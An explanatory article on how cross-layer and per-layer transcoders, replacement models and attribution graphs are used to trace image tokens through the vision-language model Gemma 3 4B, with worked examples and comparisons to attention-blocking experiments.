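# Cross-layer transcoders and replacement models for tracing image tokens in vision-language models

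## What are image tokens, transcoders and replacement models?

A vision-language model is a neural network that takes images and text as input and produces text. The models discussed here consist of a vision encoder, which turns pixels into vectors, and a language model, which processes those vectors together with the words of the prompt. Training sets the billions of numbers inside such a network, but nobody can tell how the network arrives at an answer just by reading them. The field of mechanistic interpretability tries to reconstruct the computation in terms a person can follow.

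One of its methods replaces some of the network's blocks with transcoders, each a sparse, readable substitute for one block. A researcher can then draw a graph of what caused a particular output. Researchers developed the method on models that read only text. Two groups have since applied it to a whole vision-language model: Yang, Xiong and colleagues (2026), in *Circuit Tracing in Vision–Language Models*, and Damianos, Voukoutis and colleagues (2026), in *Transcoders Trace Visual Grounding and Hallucinations in Vision-Language Models*. Both groups worked on Gemma 3 4B, so it is the example throughout.

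### From pixels to image tokens

Gemma 3 is a family of open models that Google DeepMind released in March 2025. According to the *Gemma 3 Technical Report* (2025), the versions with 4, 12 and 27 billion parameters share a 417-million-parameter vision encoder, while the 1-billion-parameter version has none. The encoder is a variant of SigLIP, a transformer trained to match pictures with captions. Google DeepMind kept the encoder frozen while training the language model, so only the language side adapted.

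*Dynamic Token Merging for Efficient Vision-Language Models* (Gu, Sie and colleagues, 2026) describes how an image becomes tokens. Software first resizes the image to 896 × 896 pixels. The encoder divides it into a 64 × 64 grid of patches, each 14 × 14 pixels, and computes one vector for each of the 4,096 patches. Average pooling then merges the vectors in each 4 × 4 block of patches into one, which leaves a 16 × 16 grid. A learned matrix projects each of these 256 vectors to 2,560 numbers, the width of the language model. The resulting vectors are the image tokens, which sit next to the vectors for words in the language model's input sequence.

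Each image token corresponds only loosely to a square of 56 × 56 pixels, because the encoder has already mixed information between patches. Image tokens are also harder to interpret than word tokens. A word token's vector comes from a lookup table with about 262,000 entries, so one can always tell which piece of text it is, but image tokens have no such table.

The number 256 is fixed, so a photograph of a blank wall takes up as many tokens as a page of small print. According to the Gemma 3 technical report, text can become unreadable and small objects can disappear at this resolution. To address this, Gemma 3 can cut an image into several crops and encode each one separately, but this uses more tokens. The *Gemma 4 Technical Report* (2026) describes a more flexible successor, with maximum budgets from 70 to 1,120 tokens per image.

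### The language model

The language model in Gemma 3 4B has 34 layers. At each position in the sequence, whether it holds a word or a piece of the otter, the model keeps a running vector of 2,560 numbers, the residual stream. Every layer contains an attention block and an MLP (multilayer perceptron), and each of these computes something from the stream and adds the result back to it. Leaving out some rescaling steps, one layer does this at each position:

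$$x_{\text{mid}} = x + \text{Attention}(x,\ \text{streams at other positions})$$

$$x_{\text{next}} = x_{\text{mid}} + \text{MLP}(x_{\text{mid}})$$

Attention moves information between positions, while the MLP works on each position separately. Both only add their outputs to a token's vector, so the vector at the top of the model is the sum of the token's starting vector and the outputs of all the blocks below.

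Gemma 3 treats images and text differently in attention. A text token receives information only from itself and earlier positions, as in most language models, whereas the tokens of one image exchange information in both directions. They receive nothing from text that comes later. If the otter comes first and the question second, then the residual streams at the 256 image positions are the same at every layer whatever the question is. Any use of the image that is specific to the question has to happen at the text positions, after attention has carried visual information there. (Each attention block has eight query heads, the parallel units that do the carrying. Yang and colleagues give the number as 34, which is the number of layers.)

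The MLP in each layer has 10,240 hidden units, or neurons, for a total of 348,160 in the language model. Each neuron computes a number, its activation, from the incoming vector and adds a fixed output vector multiplied by that number to the MLP's output. Not every neuron stands for one thing, so listing the active neurons at a position is not enough to explain what the MLP did there.

Many neurons, however, are polysemantic, meaning that they are active on inputs that seem to have nothing in common. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) adopts the usual explanation, which is superposition. On this account, the model has to represent more concepts than it has neurons, so it spreads each concept over many neurons and uses each neuron for many concepts. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) describes a neuron in Llama-3.1-8B,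 another open model, that is active on a prompt about password-cracking software and on a prompt about the author of a Gospel. These inputs seem unrelated, but in both cases the neuron pushes the output towards the word "John", for John the Ripper and for the evangelist. Part of the apparent polysemanticity may therefore come from judging neurons by their inputs.

### Sparse autoencoders and transcoders

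The common response to polysemantic neurons is to train a second, wider network whose units are easier to read. Its units are called features, and the full set of them is a dictionary. The older kind of dictionary is the sparse autoencoder (SAE). It takes an activation vector $x$ from the model, computes a long list of feature activations $f$, and rebuilds $x$ from them:

$$f = \sigma(W_{\text{enc}}\,x + b_{\text{enc}}), \qquad \hat{x} = W_{\text{dec}}\,f + b_{\text{dec}}$$

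Each feature has an encoder vector, a row of $W_{\text{enc}}$, which determines how strongly the feature responds to $x$. The feature adds its decoder vector, a column of $W_{\text{dec}}$, to the output in proportion to its activation. The function $\sigma$ sets most activations to zero. Damianos and colleagues, for instance, use 40,960 features per layer, sixteen times the width of the stream, and allow 64 to be active at each position.

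Dictionaries can get this sparsity in several ways. Early ones used the ReLU function, which replaces negative numbers with zero, plus a penalty on the total activation. Top-k keeps the k largest values and discards the rest. JumpReLU learns a separate threshold for each feature and discards values below it. For example, if four features have values 0.2, 3.1, −1.0 and 1.4, top-k with k = 2 keeps 3.1 and 1.4, while JumpReLU with all thresholds at 1.5 keeps only 3.1. Top-k gives every position the same number of features, so a patch of empty sky gets as many as a patch full of lettering, whereas the number can vary with JumpReLU. Both groups that traced Gemma 3 4B chose top-k, and Yang and colleagues used k = 48.

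A per-layer transcoder has the same form as an SAE and a different target. It receives the input of an MLP and has to predict that MLP's output:

$$z = \text{TopK}\big(\text{ReLU}(W_{\text{enc}}\,x + b_{\text{enc}})\big), \qquad \text{TC}(x) = W_{\text{dec}}\,z + b_{\text{dec}} \approx \text{MLP}(x)$$

Training minimises the squared difference between $\text{TC}(x)$ and $\text{MLP}(x)$. The transcoder therefore approximates a step of the computation, whereas an SAE represents what the stream contains at a given point.

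The difference matters for tracing causes. Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda note in *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits* that thousands of neurons, each with its own nonlinearity, lie between an SAE feature before an MLP and one after it. The first feature's effect on the second therefore changes from input to input, and a measurement on one prompt cannot be carried over to another. A transcoder replaces these neurons, so at a single position, the direct effect of an earlier feature on a later one is the earlier feature's activation times the dot product of its decoder vector with the later feature's encoder vector. That dot product is the same for every input. Transcoder features also seem no harder to interpret than SAE features. In a blind test on Pythia-410M, a small language model, the researchers found a clear pattern in 41 of 50 randomly chosen transcoder features and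 38 of 50 SAE features, a difference too small to mean much.

### How good is the imitation?

The usual measure is the fraction of variance unexplained (FVU), the mean squared error of the reconstruction divided by the variance of the target:

$$\text{FVU} = \frac{\text{mean of } (y - \hat{y})^2}{\text{mean of } (y - \bar{y})^2}$$

Here $y$ is the true MLP output, $\hat{y}$ the reconstruction and $\bar{y}$ the average of $y$. Suppose one coordinate of an MLP's output takes the values 1, 3, 5 and 7 at four positions. The average is 4 and the variance is (9 + 1 + 1 + 9) / 4 = 5. A transcoder that predicts 1.5, 2.5, 5.5 and 6.5 is off by 0.5 each time, so its mean squared error is 0.25 and its FVU is 0.25 / 5 = 0.05. A perfect reconstruction has an FVU of 0. Always predicting the average gives an FVU of 1, and worse predictions give more than 1.

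The made-up transcoder does about as well as real ones. Damianos and colleagues report an average FVU of 0.049 for their transcoders on Gemma 3 4B and 0.048 for comparable SAEs. FVU depends on the data used to measure it, so a dictionary with a low FVU on text may have a much higher one on images.

FVU is also less informative about the model's behaviour than it looks. In *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders*, Shabalin and Piotrowski (2026) kept only the most active neurons in each MLP of Gemma 3 4B, set the others to zero and corrected the result with a trained linear map. This gave a clearly worse FVU than transcoders did, but it kept the model's predictions closer to the original model's. Evidently, some of what a transcoder learns to reconstruct has little effect on the model's predictions.

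The same experiments bear on a wider dispute about whether learned features are needed at all. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, found that neurons give as sparse a description as SAE features do. Cammarata goes further in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, an essay of October 2026, arguing that superposition was the wrong explanation for the classic polysemantic neurons in image models. Shabalin and Piotrowski found that many transcoder features are near-copies of single neurons, with encoder and decoder vectors that point in almost the same directions as the neuron's own. In Gemma 3 4B, these copies account for almost none of the feature activity in early layers but more than half from the middle of the model on.

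However, neurons are not clearly better than transcoders. On 1,500 two-word phrases from web text, the transcoder feature that best detected a phrase was most active on that phrase in about three quarters of cases, while the best neuron almost never was. inneratom-ai (2026), in *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, measured how many neurons a model must keep at each position for its predictions to stay nearly unchanged. Across the Gemma 3 family, the share falls with model size from 37.9 to 21.5 percent, but the largest model still needs about twenty times as many neurons as the smallest. A fifth of all neurons at every position is a lot to interpret. These comparisons of neurons with transcoders used text, so it is unclear which work better for image tokens.

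### Cross-layer transcoders

A feature in a per-layer transcoder contributes to the output of one MLP. In a cross-layer transcoder (CLT) a feature still reads the residual stream at one layer, but it contributes to the MLP output of that layer and of every later one. It therefore has one encoder vector and several decoder vectors. Ameisen and colleagues write the reconstruction of the MLP output at layer $\ell$ as a sum over source layers:

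$$a^{\ell} = \text{JumpReLU}(W_{\text{enc}}^{\ell}\,x^{\ell}), \qquad \hat{y}^{\ell} = \sum_{\ell'=1}^{\ell} W_{\text{dec}}^{\ell' \to \ell}\,a^{\ell'}$$

In a model with three layers, these decoder matrices exist:

| Features that read at | Output of MLP 1 | Output of MLP 2 | Output of MLP 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Layer 1 | $W^{1\to1}$ | $W^{1\to2}$ | $W^{1\to3}$ |
| Layer 2 | none | $W^{2\to2}$ | $W^{2\to3}$ |
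| Layer 3 | none | none | $W^{3\to3}$ |

Each column gives one reconstruction. For the third MLP it is $\hat{y}^3 = W^{1\to3}a^1 + W^{2\to3}a^2 + W^{3\to3}a^3$. The lower left of the table is empty because a layer cannot affect the layers before it. Per-layer transcoders use only the three matrices on the diagonal instead of all six. With 34 layers, a CLT would need 595 matrices and per-layer transcoders would need 34, which is the main reason CLTs are computationally demanding.

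The extra matrices are meant to shorten explanations. Suppose layer 1 detects fur, and the MLPs of layers 1, 2 and 3 all add to the stream in response. Per-layer transcoders need a fur feature in each layer, so the graph shows a chain of three features. A CLT can represent the same thing with one feature at layer 1 and its three decoder vectors. This spreading of one feature over several layers is called cross-layer superposition. Training encourages the compact solution because it minimises the reconstruction error summed over all layers plus a penalty on active features.

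In *Gemma Scope 2*, a collection of ready-made dictionaries for Gemma 3, McDougall, Conmy and colleagues (2025) try to address part of the problem with less computation. Their skip transcoders add a term $W_{\text{skip}}\,x$ to the reconstruction. This term is a direct linear path from the MLP's input to its output, so features don't have to represent the linear part of what the MLP does, but the path doesn't extend beyond that layer's MLP.

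### Replacement models

A replacement model is the language model with every MLP replaced by transcoders, which can be per-layer or cross-layer. The attention blocks stay the same, and in Gemma 3 4B so does everything before the language model, including SigLIP, the pooling and the projection. An explanation built on the replacement model therefore starts from the 256 image tokens and does not show how the encoder produced them.

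The replacement is far from exact. Ameisen and colleagues tested their largest CLT on an 18-layer text model and found that the replacement model's most likely next token matched the original's on 50 percent of prompts. They excluded prompts where the original was wrong or more than 80 percent confident, so the figure would presumably be higher on ordinary text. Errors also accumulate across layers. The first transcoder's output is slightly off, so the second layer receives a slightly wrong stream, of a kind that never occurred in its transcoder's training, and that transcoder adds its own error.

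To study one particular prompt, researchers therefore build a local replacement model. They run the original model on the prompt and record its attention patterns, its normalisation factors (the rescaling steps left out above) and the output of every MLP at every position. Then they subtract the transcoder's reconstruction from each recorded output. What remains is the error term:

$$e^{\ell} = y^{\ell} - \hat{y}^{\ell}$$

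The error term is the MLP's output minus the transcoder's reconstruction of it. If one coordinate of the output was 5 and the transcoder gave 5.5, the error term there is −0.5. The local replacement model freezes the recorded attention patterns and normalisation factors and adds each error term back to its reconstruction. The residual stream entering the first layer is the same as in the original model, so after the correction the stream entering the second layer is too. The same holds for every later layer, so the final output matches the original exactly.

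This match holds by construction, so it is no evidence that the transcoders are any good. A transcoder that returned zero for every input would match just as well, because the error terms would make up the whole difference. A more useful measure is how much of the effect on the output runs through readable features and how much through error terms, which the method does not explain. The match also does not guarantee that the two models work in the same way. The error terms are constants recorded for one prompt, so they no longer fit once somebody changes a feature's activation, and the local replacement model may then respond differently from the original. Ameisen and colleagues checked this with such interventions on text. Their predictions were reasonably good a few layers above the change and much worse many layers above it.

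An attribution graph depicts the local replacement model for a single prompt. Its weighted edges show how much each input token, feature and error term contributes to later features and to the output.

### A short history

Dunefsky and colleagues published their work on transcoders in June 2024, with experiments on text models of up to 1.4 billion parameters. They credit earlier authors with proposing the idea, which nobody had explored. The cross-layer design also dates from 2024. It became widely known in March 2025, when Ameisen and colleagues at Anthropic used it to build attribution graphs for their 18-layer model and for the commercial model Claude 3.5 Haiku. Later in 2025, *Gemma Scope 2* provided transcoders, all trained on text, for every size of Gemma 3. It has cross-layer transcoders only for the 270M and 1B models, which have no vision encoder.

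Yang and colleagues presented the first circuit tracing on a vision-language model in February 2026, and Damianos and colleagues followed in May. Both used per-layer transcoders. In April, *Can Cross-Layer Transcoders Replace Vision Transformer Activations?* (2026) applied CLTs to vision transformers, the type of network that SigLIP belongs to, without a language model attached. No published trace of a whole vision-language model uses a CLT, so the evidence for preferring them on image tokens is indirect. It comes from results on text models and vision encoders, and from the shortcomings of the per-layer traces.

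## How is an attribution graph built when the prompt contains an image?

An attribution graph explains how a model produces one output token on one prompt. Given a photograph of a sea otter and the words "This is the image of a", Gemma 3 4B continues with "sea" and then "otter". The name takes up two tokens, so Yang and colleagues needed two graphs to trace it. The construction is almost the same as for text, but an image changes where the graph begins and which positions it can connect. It also worsens a known weakness of the method, its treatment of attention.

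### From a run of the model to a set of nodes

The researcher first runs the vision-language model on the image and text, then builds a local replacement model with the attention patterns, normalisation factors and error terms fixed at their values from that run. Each feature gets a separate node at every position where its activation is above zero. For example, a fur feature that is active at thirty image positions gets thirty nodes, each with its own activation and edges.

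Ameisen and colleagues use four kinds of node:

| Node | What it adds to the residual stream | Incoming edges | Outgoing edges |
|---|---|---|---|
| Embedding | The starting vector of one token | No | Yes |
| Feature | Its activation times its decoder vector | Yes | Yes |
| Error | The part of one MLP's output that the transcoder missed | No | Yes |
| Output | Nothing, since it stands for a possible next token | Yes | No |

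Error nodes have no incoming edges because the method does not explain how the error arose. An output node holds a logit, the score that the model gives a possible next token before it converts the scores to probabilities. Yang and colleagues add output nodes for the most likely tokens, up to ten, until these tokens cover 95 percent of the probability.

The graph leaves out every inactive feature, which keeps it small but can omit causes of the model's output. In Claude 3.5 Haiku, Ameisen and colleagues found "can't answer" features that are inactive when features for familiar names are active. The model answers partly because the "can't answer" features are inactive, but they appear in the graph only if a researcher already suspects they matter and adds them by hand.

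### What an edge measures

Suppose that feature $s$ is active at an image position and feature $t$ is active at a text position in a higher layer. The edge from $s$ to $t$ measures how much $s$ adds to the preactivation of $t$, the number that the encoder computes before the activation function sets most values to zero. It is the product of the source's activation and a weight:

$$A_{s\to t} = a_s\,w_{s\to t}, \qquad w_{s\to t} = d_s^{\top}\,J_{s\to t}\,u_t$$

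Here $a_s$ is the activation of $s$, $d_s$ is its decoder vector and $u_t$ is the encoder vector of $t$. The Jacobian $J_{s\to t}$ describes how a change in the residual stream at $s$ changes the stream at $t$. For an output node, the vector the model uses to score that token replaces $u_t$.

A Jacobian normally holds only for very small changes, but this one holds for changes of any size because every step between the two features is linear. The calculation fixes the attention patterns and normalisation factors at their recorded values and ignores any effect that passes through an MLP between them. The only remaining operations are copying, multiplying by fixed matrices and adding.

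In each layer, a contribution can stay at its own position in the residual stream, or an attention head can carry it to another position. The head's QK circuit (for "query" and "key") computes an attention weight for each pair of positions. Its OV circuit (for "output" and "value") multiplies the vector at the source position by a fixed matrix, and the head adds the result, scaled by the attention weight, at the destination. Freezing the attention pattern makes the attention weights constant, which leaves only the linear operation of the OV circuit.

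If $s$ is in layer 3 and $t$ is in layer 4, then only the attention block of layer 4 lies between them. Leaving out the rescaling steps, the weight is a sum over that block's heads:

$$w_{s\to t} = \sum_h \alpha_h\; d_s^{\top} M_h\, u_t$$

The attention weight of head $h$ from the text position to the image position is $\alpha_h$, and $M_h$ is the head's OV matrix. If only one head gives this image position noticeable weight, with $\alpha_h = 0.02$ and $d_s^{\top} M_h u_t = 2.5$, the edge weight is $0.02 \times 2.5 = 0.05$. An image feature with an activation of 4 then adds $4 \times 0.05 = 0.2$ to the text feature.

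When the features are further apart, there are more routes. The contribution might cross to the text in layer 4 or layer 7, or go to another image position first. Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025) point out in *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions* that the number of routes grows exponentially with the number of layers between the features. The routes don't have to be listed, because the Jacobian contains their sum. One backward pass through the model, the same procedure that computes derivatives during training, gives all the incoming edges of one target. The computation needed for the whole graph is therefore proportional to the number of active features. For long prompts, Ameisen and colleagues work backwards from the output, taking the most influential features first.

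An edge covers only the direct effect. If the image feature also activates an intermediate feature that activates $t$, the graph shows this path as two more edges. The indirect effect can be larger than the direct one. In *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, Hanna and Ameisen (2026) gave Qwen3 text models prompts such as "Someone who handles financial records is", where the model has to write "an" because "accountant" comes next. Amplifying the features for "accountant" made "an" much more likely. When they held all other features fixed, so that only direct effects remained, the same change had much less effect and hurt as often as it helped. A weak direct edge from an image feature to the output therefore doesn't show that the feature is unimportant.

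### The cross-layer form

A feature in a cross-layer transcoder has one decoder vector for each MLP output to which it contributes. Its edge adds up the effects of all the decoder vectors that take effect before the target reads the stream:

$$A_{s\to t} = a_s \sum_{\ell=\ell_s}^{\ell_t-1} \left(d_s^{\,\ell}\right)^{\top} J_{\ell\to t}\; u_t$$

The source reads at layer $\ell_s$ and the target at layer $\ell_t$. The sum stops at $\ell_t-1$ because the target reads the input to its layer's MLP, before that MLP adds its output. With a per-layer transcoder, only the $\ell=\ell_s$ term exists, so the sum reduces to the earlier formula.

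For example, a fur feature might read at layer 1 with an activation of 4, and a text feature at layer 4. If the fur feature's decoder vectors for layers 1, 2 and 3 give weights of 0.02, 0.02 and 0.01, the total weight is 0.05 and the edge is again 0.2. If three per-layer fur features made the same contributions, each with an activation of 4, they would have separate edges of 0.08, 0.08 and 0.04 to the text feature, plus edges among themselves. The cross-layer graph is simpler, but it doesn't show at which layer the contribution entered the stream.

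### Why the incoming edges add up

The residual stream is a sum, and this makes it possible to divide a feature's input among its causes. Let $v_s$ be the vector that a source adds to the stream. For an embedding node it is the token's starting vector, for an error node it is the error term, and for a per-layer feature it is $a_s d_s$. The frozen heads move these vectors around and multiply them by fixed matrices, but they never multiply one by another. The stream that $t$ reads is therefore the sum of the transformed vectors:

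$$x_t = \sum_s J_{s\to t}^{\top}\, v_s$$

The encoder takes the dot product of this stream with $u_t$. Since the dot product of a sum is the sum of the dot products, the preactivation $h_t$ is

$$h_t = x_t^{\top} u_t = \sum_s v_s^{\top} J_{s\to t}\, u_t = \sum_s A_{s\to t}$$

Yang and colleagues give the same result for Gemma 3 4B, but it needs a small correction because their transcoders also have biases (fixed numbers added regardless of the input). These biases contribute a constant that belongs to no node, so the edges add up to the preactivation minus that constant.

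An active feature's activation equals its preactivation under both top-k and JumpReLU, so the edges account for how strongly the feature fires. With top-k, they don't fully account for why it fires at all, because that also depends on the preactivations of other features, and the graph has no edges for this dependence. With k = 48, for example, a feature with a high preactivation is still set to zero if 48 others are higher.

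According to Hanna and Ameisen, the direct effects are exact only when the attention patterns and normalisation factors are held fixed.

### Image tokens as sources

In a text prompt, the lowest nodes are word embeddings. When the prompt contains an image, the 256 vectors that come out of the projection take their place at the image positions, while the words of the prompt keep their usual embeddings. The edge from image token $i$ to a feature $t$ has no separate activation, because the vector $v_i$ already has its full size:

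$$A_{i\to t} = v_i^{\top}\, J_{i\to t}\, u_t$$

This edge measures the contribution of the whole vector, so it doesn't separate the colour of the fur from its texture, or either from information the encoder has mixed in from the rest of the picture. Word embeddings aren't split up either, but the reader knows which word each one represents.

Damianos and colleagues convert each image token's index back to pixel coordinates so that they can draw the sources on the photograph. If the tokens run row by row and numbering starts at 0, token 137 is in row 8 and column 9 of the 16 × 16 grid. Its square begins 448 pixels from the top of the resized image and 504 pixels from the left. This position is only a rough guide to where the token's information came from.

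Image positions also have error nodes, which can stop the tracing. Ameisen and colleagues saw this with text when they gave Claude 3.5 Haiku a malware request with scrambled spelling. Almost all the nodes on the scrambled words were error nodes, so the researchers could not trace what had activated the features behind the model's refusal. They suspect that the prompt was too unlike the transcoder's training data. Image tokens may be at least as unlike the training data of a transcoder trained only on text.

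### Attention in both directions, and still no cycles

For text, Ameisen and colleagues list the possible sources of a feature as the nodes in earlier layers at the same or an earlier position. This list is incomplete for Gemma 3, where an image token also receives information from later tokens of the same image. Google's *Gemma explained* confirms that the model uses bidirectional attention only with image inputs. According to a comment in the code of vLLM, a program for running language models, this attention is limited to tokens of the same image. If a prompt contains two images, information can pass from the first to the second but not back.

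A feature at the top left of the otter photograph can thus have an incoming edge from the bottom right, which comes later in the sequence. Among 256 tokens, bidirectional attention allows 65,536 source-destination pairs, compared with 32,896 for ordinary attention, counting each token's attention to itself. Yang and colleagues added support for Gemma 3 with images to circuit-tracer, an open-source library for making attribution graphs, and adapted their graphs to bidirectional attention. They suspect that bidirectional attention and the SigLIP encoder both make tracing harder, but they had no second model for comparison.

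The graph has no cycles, even when two image tokens attend to each other, because every edge leads to a higher layer. For example, a feature at position 10 in layer 3 may contribute to a feature at position 200 in layer 4, which contributes to a feature at position 10 in layer 5. This path returns to position 10, but at a different node. A feature reads the residual stream before its own layer's MLP has written to it, so it can't affect itself or any other feature in that layer. The same holds for cross-layer transcoders, whose features write to their own layer's MLP output at the earliest. Embedding and error nodes have no incoming edges, and output nodes have no outgoing ones. A path can therefore pass through at most one feature in each of the 34 layers. Because all paths end, one can add up a node's influence over all of them.

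In a text graph, paths run upwards through the layers and never back to an earlier word, which makes them easier to follow. Within an image, paths still run upwards through the layers but can go back and forth between positions, so a feature at one position may depend on evidence from any part of the picture.

The residual streams at the image positions don't depend on a question that comes later, so the features there and the edges between them don't either. A researcher could in principle compute this part of the graph once and reuse it for other questions. Only the edges into text positions and outputs would be new.

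The distance between the image and the question also affects which paths an edge can take. According to the *Gemma 3 Technical Report*, five out of every six layers use local attention, which reaches back only 1,024 tokens, and the sixth uses global attention. A 34-layer model that starts with local layers therefore has five global layers. One image and a short question fit within 1,024 tokens, so every layer can carry visual information to the text. In a long conversation, a question may be too far from the image for a local layer to connect them in one step. A direct edge from an image feature to that question would then have to pass through a global layer or through positions in between.

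### Many weak edges

Suppose that a text feature stands for "sea animal" and has the following inputs:

| Source | Number of features | Activation | Weight | Each edge | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Features at image positions | 20 | 4 | 0.05 | 0.2 | 4.0 |
| Feature at a text position | 1 | 6 | 0.4 | 2.4 | 2.4 |

The single text feature has the strongest edge, twelve times as strong as that of any image feature, but the image features together contribute 4.0 out of 6.4, or 62.5 percent. Someone who reads the list of edges from the top would wrongly conclude that the feature depends mainly on the text.

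The numbers are invented, but attention weights give a reason to expect this kind of pattern. A head's weights add up to 1 for each destination, so a head that spread them evenly over the 256 image tokens would give each a weight of about 0.004. At the earlier calculation's weight of 0.02, twenty image positions would take up 40 percent of one head's attention. Contributions at the text feature's own position can reach it through the residual stream without being scaled down by attention weights. Large vectors or several heads in parallel can make up for small attention weights, so image edges aren't necessarily weak.

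Combining the sources changes the result. Yang and colleagues group features with similar functions by hand and add up the edges between groups. The twenty image features would then have a single edge of 4.0, if someone recognised that they belonged together and they were still in the graph. A rule that removed small edges individually would delete all twenty.

### What frozen attention and the missing encoder leave out

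Because the attention patterns are constants, the graph shows what the heads carried from one position to another but not why they attended there. Ameisen and colleagues give an example from Claude 3.5 Haiku, in which a text mentions Aunt Sally and later breaks off after "Aunt", and the model adds "Sally". The graph connects the first "Sally" to the answer, which is correct but explains very little. It leaves out the more interesting step, in which the model picked out this word because it had followed "Aunt" before. In a multiple-choice question about the end of the Second World War, the graph traces the answer "B" to the letter B in the list of options but does not show how the model recognised 1945 as the right year. The researchers call their graphs "essentially useless" in many such cases.

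Questions about images are likely to be among these cases. For a photograph of a brown door next to a blue bed and the question "What colour is the door?", a graph might show features for brown at the door's positions contributing to the output "brown". If the question were about the bed, the image features would be the same, but the model would have to answer "blue". The question can change the answer by changing the attention weights, so that the heads carry different information from the image, or by changing what the MLPs at the text positions do with information that the heads carry regardless of the question. An attribution graph explains the second process but takes the attention weights as given.

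The graph can still show whether the image affects the answer. Damianos and colleagues paired photographs with questions that don't need them, such as "What is 20 + 30?", and found hardly any connection between the image tokens and the answer. So the method does not connect every image to every output. Explaining why the heads carried so little relevant information would again require studying attention.

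Leaving the vision encoder out of the graph also makes it hard to tell whether an error began in the encoder or in the language model. Yang and colleagues traced an image of a hand with six fingers, for which Gemma 3 4B gave the number as five. They found no feature for six in the graph and suspect that SigLIP didn't represent the extra finger strongly enough, although they also consider that the language model may have not used that information. The graph can't settle this because it starts from SigLIP's output and contains only active features, so a feature for six that other features had suppressed would be missing too. Telling these explanations apart would require testing the 256 image tokens directly for information about the number of fingers.

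### Blocking attention

Zhang, Yadav and colleagues cut connections inside four models of the LLaVA family to find out which ones the models need (*Cross-modal Information Flow in Multimodal Large Language Models*, CVPR 2025). LLaVA models are open vision-language models that also feed image tokens into a language model. They were tested on six types of question about photographs, with an average of about 920 examples per type. Some questions asked the model to choose between two materials or two pieces of furniture, while others asked where something was or whether two objects had something in common. The researchers kept only questions that a model had answered correctly.

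To block a connection, they set the attention weights from one group of positions to another to zero. They did this in nine neighbouring layers at a time, moved this window through the model, and recorded the relative change in the probability of the correct answer. If the probability falls from 0.90 to 0.36, for example, the change is −60 percent. The main results are for LLaVA-1.5-13B, which has 40 layers:

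| Blocked connection | Where it had an effect | Change in the answer's probability |
|---|---|---|
| From the image to the question | Layers 0 to 4 | About −60% on average |
| From the image to the question | Around layer 10 | About −21% on average for four question types, less for the other two |
| From the question to the last position | Middle layers | Up to about −30% when choosing between attributes |
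| From the image to the last position | Almost nowhere | Very small, with a slight effect for one question type |

The model produces its answer at the last position, so visual information seems to reach the answer mostly through the question. Zhang and colleagues then separated the image tokens that covered the objects in the question from all the others. Blocking the other tokens harmed the answers most in the lowest layers, while blocking the object tokens harmed them most around layer 10. The model apparently adds general information about the picture to the question first, and selects details such as the door or the bed later. Freezing attention hides how the model makes that later selection.

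If Gemma 3 4B works the same way, most of the important edges from image features should end at the words of the question, with few going straight to the output. That is a reasonable guess, but LLaVA's image tokens attend only to earlier positions, while Gemma's exchange information in both directions. This could change when the text tokens pick up image information and from which positions. The experiment also uses a window of nine layers, so it can't assign an effect to a single layer. A small drop doesn't prove that a connection is unused, because the other 31 layers can still carry the same information.

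Blocking has an advantage over the graph because it tests the original model, including all the resulting changes in later layers. It can show that the answer depends on attention from the question to the door, but not what in the question and the image produced that attention.

### Tracing the attention itself

Kamath and colleagues try to answer this with QK attributions. Before a head turns its scores into attention weights, the score for two positions depends on the residual stream at the destination, $x_q$, and the stream at the source, $x_k$. If one writes each stream as a sum of features, the score becomes a sum over pairs of features:

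$$x_q^{\top} W_{QK}\, x_k = \sum_i \sum_j a_i\, a_j \left(v_i^{\top} W_{QK}\, v_j\right) + \text{terms for biases and errors}$$

The matrix $W_{QK}$ combines the head's query and key matrices, $a_i$ and $v_i$ are the activation and vector of a feature at the destination, and $a_j$ and $v_j$ are those of a feature at the source. For the question about the door, one would hope to find a large term for a pair such as "asks about a door" and "part of a door". In the Aunt Sally example, the researchers found such pairs between features for names of aunts and uncles at the source and at the destination. When they removed these features from the source side of the relevant heads, Claude 3.5 Haiku stopped repeating "Sally" and predicted common names for aunts instead.

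The method must also identify which attention heads matter for each edge. This is difficult in transcoder graphs because one edge can combine a huge number of routes through different heads. Kamath and colleagues therefore switched to SAEs on the residual stream of every layer, so that each edge spans one layer and passes through at most one head at a time. This let them measure each head's contribution, but the path through the MLPs was no longer linear, and that linearity was the main reason for using transcoders. They had also tried two ways of adding features for the attention layers, but these accumulated more error from layer to layer, and error nodes dominated the results.

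Even a complete list of pairs would not fully explain an attention pattern, because positions compete for attention. A high score at the door matters only relative to the scores elsewhere, and an image adds 256 positions. If 48 features described each position, then for one word of the question, a single head would have 48 × 48 = 2,304 pairs for each image token and almost 590,000 for the whole image. The calculation also has to account for how Gemma 3 rescales its queries and keys and rotates them according to position.

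Other researchers change or replace the attention blocks. *Intrinsically Interpretable Attention via Sparse Post-Training* (2025) describes how to make a model's attention sparse through further training. On ten graphs for simple text tasks, the sparse version of GPT-2 needed 16.1 times fewer pairs of positions and 3.4 times fewer heads to account for 90 percent of the attribution. The graphs are simpler, but they describe the retrained model rather than the original.

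*Towards Understanding the Nature of Attention with Low-Rank Sparse Decomposition* (2025) leaves the original model unchanged and trains a sparse substitute for its attention, called Lorsa. Together with transcoders, Lorsa gave a clear graph of the "Aunt Sally" kind of repetition in a two-layer model, which was too small for much else. In the review of circuit tracing introduced by Lindsey, Nanda and McGrath, Hanna, Lewis and Ameisen reported that nobody had yet reproduced the attention extension of attribution graphs on open models. By 2026, Neuronpedia's *Circuit Tracing with Interpretable Attention* offered graphs of Qwen3-1.7B, made by the OpenMOSS team at Fudan University, that include both transcoder and Lorsa nodes. For each Lorsa node, the graphs list the pairs of features that led it to attend from one position to another. Qwen3-1.7B is a text model, and the case studies in the other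 work also use text, so it is not yet known how well any of these methods handles image tokens.

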